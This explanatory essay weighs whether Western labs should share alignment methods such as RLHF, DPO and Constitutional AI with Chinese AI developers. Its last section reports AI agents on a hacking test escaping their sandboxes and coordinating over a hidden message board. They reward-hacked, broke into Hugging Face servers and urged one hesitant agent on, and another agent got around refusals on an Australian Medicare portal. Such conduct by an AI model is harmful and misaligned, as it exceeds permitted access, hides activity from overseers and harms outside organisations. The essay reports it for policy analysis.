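# Whether Western Labs Should Share Alignment Techniques with Chinese AI Developers

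## What would sharing alignment techniques with Chinese developers involve?

AI alignment is research on making AI models behave as their developers or users intend. An alignment technique is a method for doing this, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent. Research on the safety of the most advanced models has a longer history in the United States than in China. Some researchers and officials therefore argue that Western companies should help Chinese developers make their models safer, while others think this would be a mistake.

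In this dispute, alignment techniques are usually compared to a car's brakes. Supporters of sharing want a rival to have good brakes because a crash would hurt bystanders in every country, while opponents answer that a driver with better brakes goes faster. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. His figures are illustrative. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that an army or a power company is more likely to put AI in charge of something important once the AI seems controllable. RAND does not oppose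 contact with China, but it prefers talks about management and reporting to talks about technical methods, so much of the disagreement is about how technical the help should be.

The American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) hold much of the knowledge at issue. The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group also train large models, and researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab and at universities such as Tsinghua and Fudan work on safety. Relations between the American and Chinese companies are not good. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that the three American firms share information with one another to catch Chinese labs that train their own models on the outputs of American ones.

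The US and Chinese governments are organised differently, which affects who could share alignment techniques. The US Commerce Department has a small agency for testing AI models, with a budget of about $15 million a year. Chinese officials have wide authority over technology firms, but they divide AI oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and several other bodies. Lee and Hedlin observed in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that China has no central agency specialising in AI safety.

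### What could change hands

A training recipe is the full set of instructions for turning a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant. It covers which data to use, in what order and proportions, with what settings, and when to stop. A central part is preference fine-tuning, or further training on judgements of which answers are better. When people supply the judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Recipes are probably the most useful thing to share with a developer. They are also the most contested, because a developer can use the same recipe to instil almost any values. RAND gives the example that RLHF could push a model towards freedom and equality or towards the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

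Refusal training data typically pair dangerous or abusive requests with the replies the developer wants the model to give. The data are text, so anyone who has them can copy them in seconds. A Western data set would not cover everything a Chinese company needs, because Chinese rules also require developers to control political content. Data sets about weapons need more care, because a set of prompts good enough to train refusals on nerve agents is also a well-informed list of questions about nerve agents.

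Researchers use interpretability tools to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They record which parts of the model become active on a given input and try to work out what each part contributes. A developer might use these tools to check whether a model gives safe answers for the reasons its trainers intended. Sharing interpretability techniques would involve sharing both code and the skill of interpreting its output, which is harder to pass on.

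Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Sheehan thinks approaches to this testing are among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange, and he mentions tests for the ability to discover new pathogens and to deliberately evade a human operator's control. Two governments can discuss which dangers to test for, and how often, without giving much away. Sharing the questions and marking scheme would reveal more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve sensitive security information, and RAND adds that a test of hacking skill could also serve as training material for hacking. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing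 only broad approaches.

A safety framework is a document that commits a developer to certain precautions once its models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the standard examples. In China, a think tank under the industry ministry released a comparable set of voluntary safety commitments, which several leading developers signed (Bucknall et al.). The Western frameworks are already public, so only experience of working under them remains to be shared, such as who in the company can actually stop a release. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) recommends exchanging such lessons.

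Incident reports describe what went wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into a website nobody had told it to touch. The West might be the side that learns from sharing them. All three of the Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND published its commentary required some form of incident reporting. Lee and Hedlin found that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, so American officials might have no reports to send to Beijing.

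### The routes, from loosest to closest

A lab that publishes a paper shares its method with everyone, including Chinese developers, without having to contact any of them. It cannot choose who reads the paper, and it does not have to answer readers' questions.

Releasing software shares more than publishing a paper, because working code settles many details that papers leave vague. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) released Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations. An international network of such institutes used it, along with a similar toolkit from Singapore, in a pilot testing exercise. Bucknall and colleagues think that general toolkits like these probably expose no sensitive details of anyone's national infrastructure.

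Governments can also brief each other, with officials deciding what to pass on and to whom. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This route is limited because officials know less than engineers. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that much of the expertise in both countries is in companies, universities and think tanks. He wants the two governments to ask for it openly and suggests a call for public comments as an easy start.

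Scientist exchanges let the people who do the work meet in person. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on AI safety research, lists people from Tsinghua, Fudan, the Shanghai AI Lab, Ant Group and Huawei, as well as a member of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Ordinary academic collaboration is far larger than any such meeting. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and that China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017. However, most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

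Joint research involves the closest contact and transfers the most knowledge. Microsoft's research laboratory in China, an example from outside alignment, gives some idea of how much. It opened in 1998, and in 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers everywhere adopted the design. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a Chinese AI company, 01.AI. Both countries gained, and no one could have predicted in 1998 which would gain more.

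Proposals for joint safety work vary widely in ambition. A commentary in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, suggests joint red-team exercises, in which researchers from both countries try to make a model misbehave, under strict protection of intellectual property. A much more ambitious proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, would merge the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of two leading labs, one American and one Chinese. The merger is meant to prevent a race by giving both countries access to the joint lab's products, and so a secure place at the frontier, and sharing alignment techniques would be almost a by-product.

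Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cooperation. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but undertook no joint project. Collaboration means that the parties work together towards a shared goal, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise.

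The distinction is useful because people who say they favour "cooperation with China on AI safety" may mean either, and the two differ greatly in what one side learns about the other. Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is close to coordination, in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two compare notes. A one-way gift of a technique fits neither definition well. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as something a country in the lead may choose to do when sharing also serves its own interests. Their precedent is the American decision in the early 1960s to share with the Soviet Union basic designs for the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

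### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats use "Track I" for talks between governments, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. Track II talks are informal and take place between private citizens, such as professors, retired generals and company researchers. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial but include some serving officials, who can listen and suggest ideas without binding their governments.

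Unofficial talks on AI are now fairly common. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West. One of the longer-running ones is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the series with taking up new issues before the governments had fully formed their positions, and attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than trust. The sums involved are small. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* records a grant of $100,000 to a Brookings dialogue on AI and one of €115,000 for a session on the biological risks of AI.

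Participants in all of these tracks mostly learn which dangers the other side takes seriously and whether its experts have thought hard about them. The tracks are not channels for transferring software or data. A professor at a Track II meeting has no right to hand over a company's training recipe, and an official at a Track I meeting usually has no copy of it. Sheehan would keep the more sensitive subjects for the government dialogue and leave the rest to Track II.

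### How much publication has already shared

Chinese engineers can already find papers on the main alignment methods online, along with several Western companies' safety frameworks and the code for running many evaluations. If Western labs decided to "share alignment techniques", that would therefore change less than the phrase suggests. It would mostly involve three things that engineers can't get from published work.

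Sharing could include unpublished details, such as the settings, data mixtures and failed attempts that a company keeps to itself. Guest and Williams, who looked for subjects that Track II participants could discuss safely, conclude that talking about best practices carries little risk as long as it stays with public information. Explaining exactly how a developer audits its models for misuse may expose facts about their architecture or training data. Even a remark that a lab has begun testing for a particular dangerous capability could lead listeners to infer, rightly or wrongly, that its models have acquired it.

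Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people pick up by working together, such as recognising from the shape of a curve that a training run is about to go bad. It may not be secret, but it is never written down, so it spreads through scientist exchanges and joint research rather than papers. Sharing could also involve deliberate help, in which someone at a Western lab works to make a Chinese developer's model safer and answers questions until the method works. A lab could do this with published methods alone. Bucknall and colleagues sort the dangers of working with a rival into four kinds (faster progress everywhere, a relative gain for the rival, the exposure of other secrets, and openings for sabotage). Most of these dangers are greater with deliberate help than with a paper that anyone can download.

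### One method, from paper to use

Constitutional AI shows where a paper differs from a working method. Anthropic wanted to train a model to be harmless without paying people to label harmful answers, so it wrote a list of principles and had an AI apply them (*Constitutional AI*, 2022).

The method has two stages. In the first, researchers take an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will answer almost anything, and give it prompts that invite harmful replies. They have it criticise each reply and rewrite it to address the criticism, then train a model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, an AI compares answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. The researchers combine these AI judgements about harmlessness with human judgements about helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant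 to give answers that score well.

That is enough for a competent reader to try the method, and some have, but they must supply their own starting assistant. The original team's model had around 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, noted that there was little information on how the method fares in smaller models, and replicated it on Llama 3-8B, a model about a sixth of that size that Meta had released for download. The success rate of attacks on the model fell by 40.8 per cent. Its helpfulness scores also fell, by 9.8 per cent, and the final version showed clear signs of model collapse, the decay that can set in when a model trains on its own poor output. Zhang suggests that a small model may not write well enough to learn from its own output. This is one replication on one model, and Zhang used a shortcut called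 direct preference optimisation, which does without the separate scoring model, so size may not be the only cause. An engineer who had run the method at several sizes could perhaps have told Zhang in advance whether size was the problem.

DeepSeek's engineers also used the method, on a far larger model and, as far as they report, without outside help. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published two years after Anthropic's paper, explains that software can check a model's answers in mathematics and programming but not in most other conversation. For the rest, the engineers used "the constitutional AI approach", with DeepSeek-V3 itself voting on the quality of answers. Their paragraph on the method doesn't list the principles or give the number of votes, so another developer would have to work those out again. It also gives no figure for harmful answers, although Anthropic's team devised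 the method to make a model harmless. The engineers report a marked improvement in subjective evaluations, meaning judgements of how good the answers are, and say they are looking for more reward methods of this general kind to advance the model's capabilities.

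## Which alignment methods also make models more capable?

Opponents of sharing suspect that developers would use many alignment methods to improve a model's answers in general, as DeepSeek did with Constitutional AI. The evidence is mixed, partly because "more capable" has two meanings. A model may gain a new ability, such as solving a harder kind of equation, or its existing abilities may become easier to use. Preference fine-tuning, the best-known alignment method, seems mostly to do the second, although a company that sells a chatbot may not care much about the difference.

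### How RLHF works

Pretraining, a language model's first and longest training, teaches it only to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 to write a short story in French about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. A version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) wrote the story. The researchers picked this example for effect, but it shows what RLHF is for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the fine-tuning.

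OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write good answers to sample prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a passable assistant, which went through three more steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The assistant writes several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them. OpenAI asked for rankings of four to nine answers at a time, since a single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.
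2. Fit a reward model. This is a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two of them predicts which answer people prefer. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that the higher-scoring answer will win about 73 per cent of the time.
3. Optimise against the reward model. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its scores rise. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original assistant.

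In symbols, the third step looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E( r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original assistant. E means the average over many prompts and answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original assistant. If the new model is ten times as likely as the original to give some answer, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3 times β. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that are unlike any the contractors ranked but happen to get high scores from the reward model.

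In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score r represents whatever the contractors preferred, and nothing in the formula refers to safety. RLHF can therefore make a model safer, more useful or both, depending on what they prefer. Most people prefer answers that are both safe and useful, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI called the fine-tuned models InstructGPT. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons. GPT-3 does better when the user first shows it a few examples of good behaviour, but InstructGPT still won 71 per cent of those comparisons. A version with 1.3 billion parameters also beat the full-size GPT-3.

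The gains in safety were smaller and less even. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41). It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but without that request the advantage disappeared, and it did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. OpenAI had put helpfulness to the user first during training and left the harder question of refusals for later. This mix of gains is far from that of Sheehan's hypothetical technique, which adds much safety and little capability.

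InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning ability that a developer gives up to align a model. They reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the fine-tuning, which raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's but left the others somewhat below. InstructGPT was therefore slightly less capable than GPT-3 on most of these tests, but far more capable at the tasks customers gave it.

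The gain also took little computing. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. The imitation stage took 4.9 and the full RLHF run took 60, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining total. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF helped more with their customers' tasks than making the model a hundred times larger. These figures are from 2022 and are a poor guide to how much computing companies use for fine-tuning now, but they do explain why a developer with few chips would want a good fine-tuning method.

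### What has changed since

Preference fine-tuning has become easier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers can do it without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Their argument starts from the RLHF objective above, whose best solution mathematicians can write down exactly. It is the original assistant with the probability of each answer multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the two models:

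r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The prediction of which answer people prefer uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. The model's own probabilities can therefore do the work of the reward model, and training has only to make this loss as small as possible:

−E( log σ( β log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ) )

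Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ turns a gap in scores into a probability. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the original model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Each pair counts for more when the model ranks it the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a model's output can degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising and answering single questions.

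*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. Zhang used it to replicate Constitutional AI. AI judges have also taken over some of the contractors' work, including at Anthropic and DeepSeek. Basic preference fine-tuning now requires a set of comparisons, many of which are public, and a one-line loss function.

### RAND's three kinds of overlap

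RAND sorts the overlap between safety and capability into three kinds. One is methods that are dual-use as they stand, such as RLHF, which can instil almost any values. This raises the worry of whose wishes the model follows, which would remain even if RLHF didn't make models more capable. InstructGPT adds a separate worry, that RLHF makes a better product.

A developer can also use a safety tool to make a model more capable. For example, it could take a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, replace the reward r in the RLHF objective with the test's scoring, and train the model to repeat successful break-ins. This is easiest when software can do the scoring, as it can when the task is to break into a practice computer. A test with only a few dozen tasks would probably teach a model little beyond those tasks, so the danger grows with the size and variety of the test.

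Finally, safety findings may give engineers ideas for more efficient models. RAND writes that interpretability research has "in a few cases" inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI models, and that the resulting models were more efficient but no safer. It adds that efficient designs help developers with fewer resources, including Chinese ones that American export controls cut off from advanced chips. Interpretability could plausibly lead to such designs, because a researcher who works out what one part of a network does can try to build a part that does the same job with less computation. But RAND doesn't name the cases, so it is hard to tell how large the efficiency gains were or whether other engineers would soon have found them anyway. The possibility still deserves some weight, because most developers would gain more from an architecture that halved the cost of training than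 from a better way of teaching refusals.

### Which safety tests track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for overlap more broadly in *Safetywashing*. They checked whether the models that do well on a large set of safety benchmarks, or standard tests, are simply the more capable models. The title means passing off a gain in capability as progress on safety.

They first built a single capability score from the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models, so one number summarised their results fairly well. Then, for each safety benchmark, they ranked the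 models by safety and by capability and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

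| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising very able models | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer, as judged by an AI | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers that people prefer, by public vote | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
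| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) | Three attack methods | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. How a researcher measures a property can matter as much as the property itself. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, while a measure that leaves accuracy out had a correlation of 0.20.

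These results don't establish that any particular safety method makes a model more capable, because Ren and colleagues compared finished models with one another and did not measure a model's abilities before and after applying a method. A high correlation between MT-Bench and capability shows that more capable models give answers people like, but not that training a model to give such answers makes it more capable. It does mean that a developer can raise its MT-Bench score by building a bigger model. If a lab offered a method and cited MT-Bench as proof that it improves safety, an official would have good reason to ask how the method affected capability.

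### Later studies

Two studies from 2026 repeat the exercise on newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One widely reported bias test shows how this happens. It tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may say John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and scores on this test correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

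Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and these two tendencies explained the results better than general ability. This fits the common complaint that refusal training makes assistants more annoying. Desai and colleagues found the same overall pattern in models from before and after October 2024, so the pattern reported in *Safetywashing* is not limited to older models.

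Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Their capability score, which combined two knowledge tests, had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, that correlation weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. The groups are small and the researchers call their analysis exploratory, so I would not rely heavily on any one of these numbers.

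The difference between companies stands out more. Models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on which company made them, and among one company's own models capability was only weakly related to safety. The worst model chose blackmail or leaking in 85 per cent of decisions, and the best in 1 per cent. This suggests that something companies do to their models affects safety separately from capability, though the study can't show what. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, also reports that safety fine-tuning made agents less vulnerable by much more than a general rise in capability would predict.

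A more capable model may also look less safe even if its makers were more careful. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 could help design a weapon, while GPT-2 could not. A test of potential harm may therefore rate GPT-5 as worse.

### The dispute over RLHF's side effects

The debate over sharing resembles an earlier one among researchers about whether anyone should have developed RLHF at all. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on RLHF for part of the period from 2017 to 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

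Christiano never thought that RLHF would be enough to make very advanced AI safe. He worked on it because more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements, and nobody could try them until the basic version worked. He thought RLHF sped up AI progress only slightly, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other researchers would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also doubted that holding back would gain much time, because people would underestimate what AI could do for longer and progress would then come more suddenly when they found out. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years, and had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

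A commenter on the post disagreed strongly. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and the commenter thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. In the commenter's view, RLHF had removed the main obstacle to selling language models, and ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The commenter thought it did not matter much that someone else would have invented RLHF eventually, because no other capability-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline by then, and developing a commercial technique earlier speeds up everything that depends on it.

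Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a free chat window that anyone could use, released when the public had not noticed how good the models had become. He and the commenter came closer on the numbers once it was clear that the commenter was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of yearly investment in AI, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 per cent to it. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress by one to four weeks, while the commenter estimated eight to sixteen.

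They still disagreed about how good the next-best method was. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one outside observer guessed, its behavior would show that imitation was no substitute. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. I think the commenter has the stronger case on RLHF's commercial value, since nearly everyone who sells a chatbot went on to use some form of preference fine-tuning. Christiano's point that others would have developed it anyway is harder to dismiss. It also matters more for sharing, because a method that many companies have strong reasons to develop will probably reach a rival whether or not anyone shares it.

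Some researchers welcome alignment methods that also make models more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that developers under competitive pressure will adopt an alignment method if it also improves their product and will be tempted to skip it if it doesn't. Its clearest example is RLHF, which every leading lab uses, including some that seem to care little about alignment. In its survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 per cent disagreed that researchers should avoid work that might also advance capabilities. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that alignment training improved large models but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. That fits Zhang's result, in which an 8-billion-parameter model became less helpful.

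Commenters on the essay raised two objections that seem right to me. The first was that the gain comes from rewarding helpful answers, while the safety part alone makes a model less useful because it refuses some requests. If a lab told its judges to ignore harm, its model would probably become more useful. The second was that alignment research might improve AI on average while dangerous AI remained easier to build than safe AI. Labs will adopt a method that sells well, but for its commercial benefits rather than its safety benefits.

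Chinese developers already have a commercial reason to adopt alignment methods that improve their products, and some have done so. They are more likely to neglect methods that only improve safety. Sharing those methods could therefore be more useful, and it would add the least to Chinese models' capabilities.

### A ranking by likely capability gain

The methods below run from the largest likely capability gain to the smallest. This order is a judgement, because few researchers have applied all the methods to the same model and measured what changed.

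1. Supervising a model's reasoning. This family includes rewarding each step of a chain of reasoning, and other ways for people to check work that is too hard for them to judge directly. Ren and colleagues found that the benchmarks used in this research are almost pure tests of capability (0.78 and 0.89), and they complain that the field has drifted into improving mathematics scores. *The case for a negative alignment tax* credits rewarding individual steps for gains in both reasoning and safety in OpenAI's o1 models. The evidence is indirect, but these methods aim at getting more right answers to hard problems, so a capability gain is close to being their purpose.

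2. Preference fine-tuning for helpfulness, including RLHF, direct preference optimisation and AI judges. The evidence here is the most direct, because OpenAI compared the same model with and without the training. The gain in usefulness was very large and the gain in test scores was nil or slightly negative. I rank it below supervised reasoning for that reason, and a reader who cares mainly about commercial value could reasonably swap the two.

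3. Dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer that uses them only as tests gains nothing except knowledge of its own model. A developer that trains on them could gain a good deal in a narrow and dangerous area. This rests on RAND's reasoning and on how reinforcement learning works, and I know of no measured case.

4. Interpretability. Most findings probably add nothing to capability, and a rare one might lead to a cheaper architecture. RAND's unnamed cases are the only evidence here, and *Safetywashing* does not cover the field. This is the least certain place in the ranking.

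5. Training against particular faults, such as giving in to jailbreaks, flattering the user or treating groups unequally. The more capable models in *Safetywashing* did no better on most of these tests and often did worse, so general ability does not seem to supply these virtues. Refusal training in particular tends to make a model turn down harmless requests as well. Wang and colleagues' larger group of models did show a modest link between capability and jailbreak resistance, which is a reason not to put the gain at exactly zero.

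6. Removing dangerous knowledge, for example by training a model to forget how to make pathogens. The method works by taking an ability away, so the expected gain is negative. The WMDP results show that the knowledge it removes otherwise grows as models become more capable.

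## Would better safety methods in China lower the risk for everyone?

A method that adds little to a model's capabilities is still worth giving to a rival only if it makes people elsewhere safer. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. An accident with a Chinese AI model could harm people outside China.
2. The methods that Western labs could share do reduce such accidents.
3. Chinese developers would use them.
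4. Using them would cut the risk by more than it added.

Sharing safety methods with Chinese developers would lower the risk for everyone only if the developers used them, the methods worked, and harm from AI crossed borders. Whether the developers would use them depends on what they already have and what their government and customers reward. Events in 2026 provided some evidence on the other two conditions, although the AI agents involved came from an American company.

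### Accidents that reach other countries

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking exercises. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and OpenAI had not meant them to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got out through an internal service for installing software. Although they were supposed to work alone, agents also used this service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up tasks. Some then looked for the answers to the exercises on other companies' computers.

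One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a Reuters report cited by Voice of America. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

The Australian case was smaller but shows more clearly how an AI failure can cross borders. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found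 no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The government's own systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

An agent run by a company in one country can break into a government's files in another without anyone telling it to. The harm in this case was slight, and a much worse accident would need a more capable agent or a more fragile target. Chinese models did not cause either incident, but neither incident depended on the company being American, and OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so an accident with a Chinese model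 could also start outside China.

The American and Chinese governments seem to accept that such accidents can cross borders. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a report would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

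Many AI accidents would mostly harm the country where they happen. If a Chinese chatbot gives bad medical advice in Mandarin, it will mostly hurt patients in China, and Western countries would have humanitarian reasons to help but few selfish ones. RAND mentions accidents that could also harm other countries, including the spread of dangerous biotechnology, international crises that begin when an autonomous weapon fails, and large accidents in AI systems on which the world economy depends. The case for sharing is strongest for methods that would help prevent accidents of this second kind.

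### Do the Western methods work?

OpenAI helped to invent RLHF and has as much experience with alignment methods as almost anyone, yet its agents broke into another company. OpenAI described the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security, CyberScoop reported. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that Western labs have much to teach Chinese developers about alignment.

OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour behind the incident. The agents cheated. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. They communicated without permission, which OpenAI thinks spread from training in which it did let agents work together. They also took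 on goals from one another. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted a signal to go ahead and set a deadline of six minutes.

Some of this behaviour became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and OpenAI says the training then reinforced this. Unauthorised communication also rose. The run used reinforcement learning, which RLHF also uses. A Chinese developer that received the recipe for such a run might therefore train models that behave the same way.

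On the other hand, the incident did not test OpenAI's full protections. OpenAI was trying to find out what its models could do, so it used weaker safeguards than it puts on its public products. Its staff also made mistakes that a better algorithm would not have prevented. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and also noticed forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

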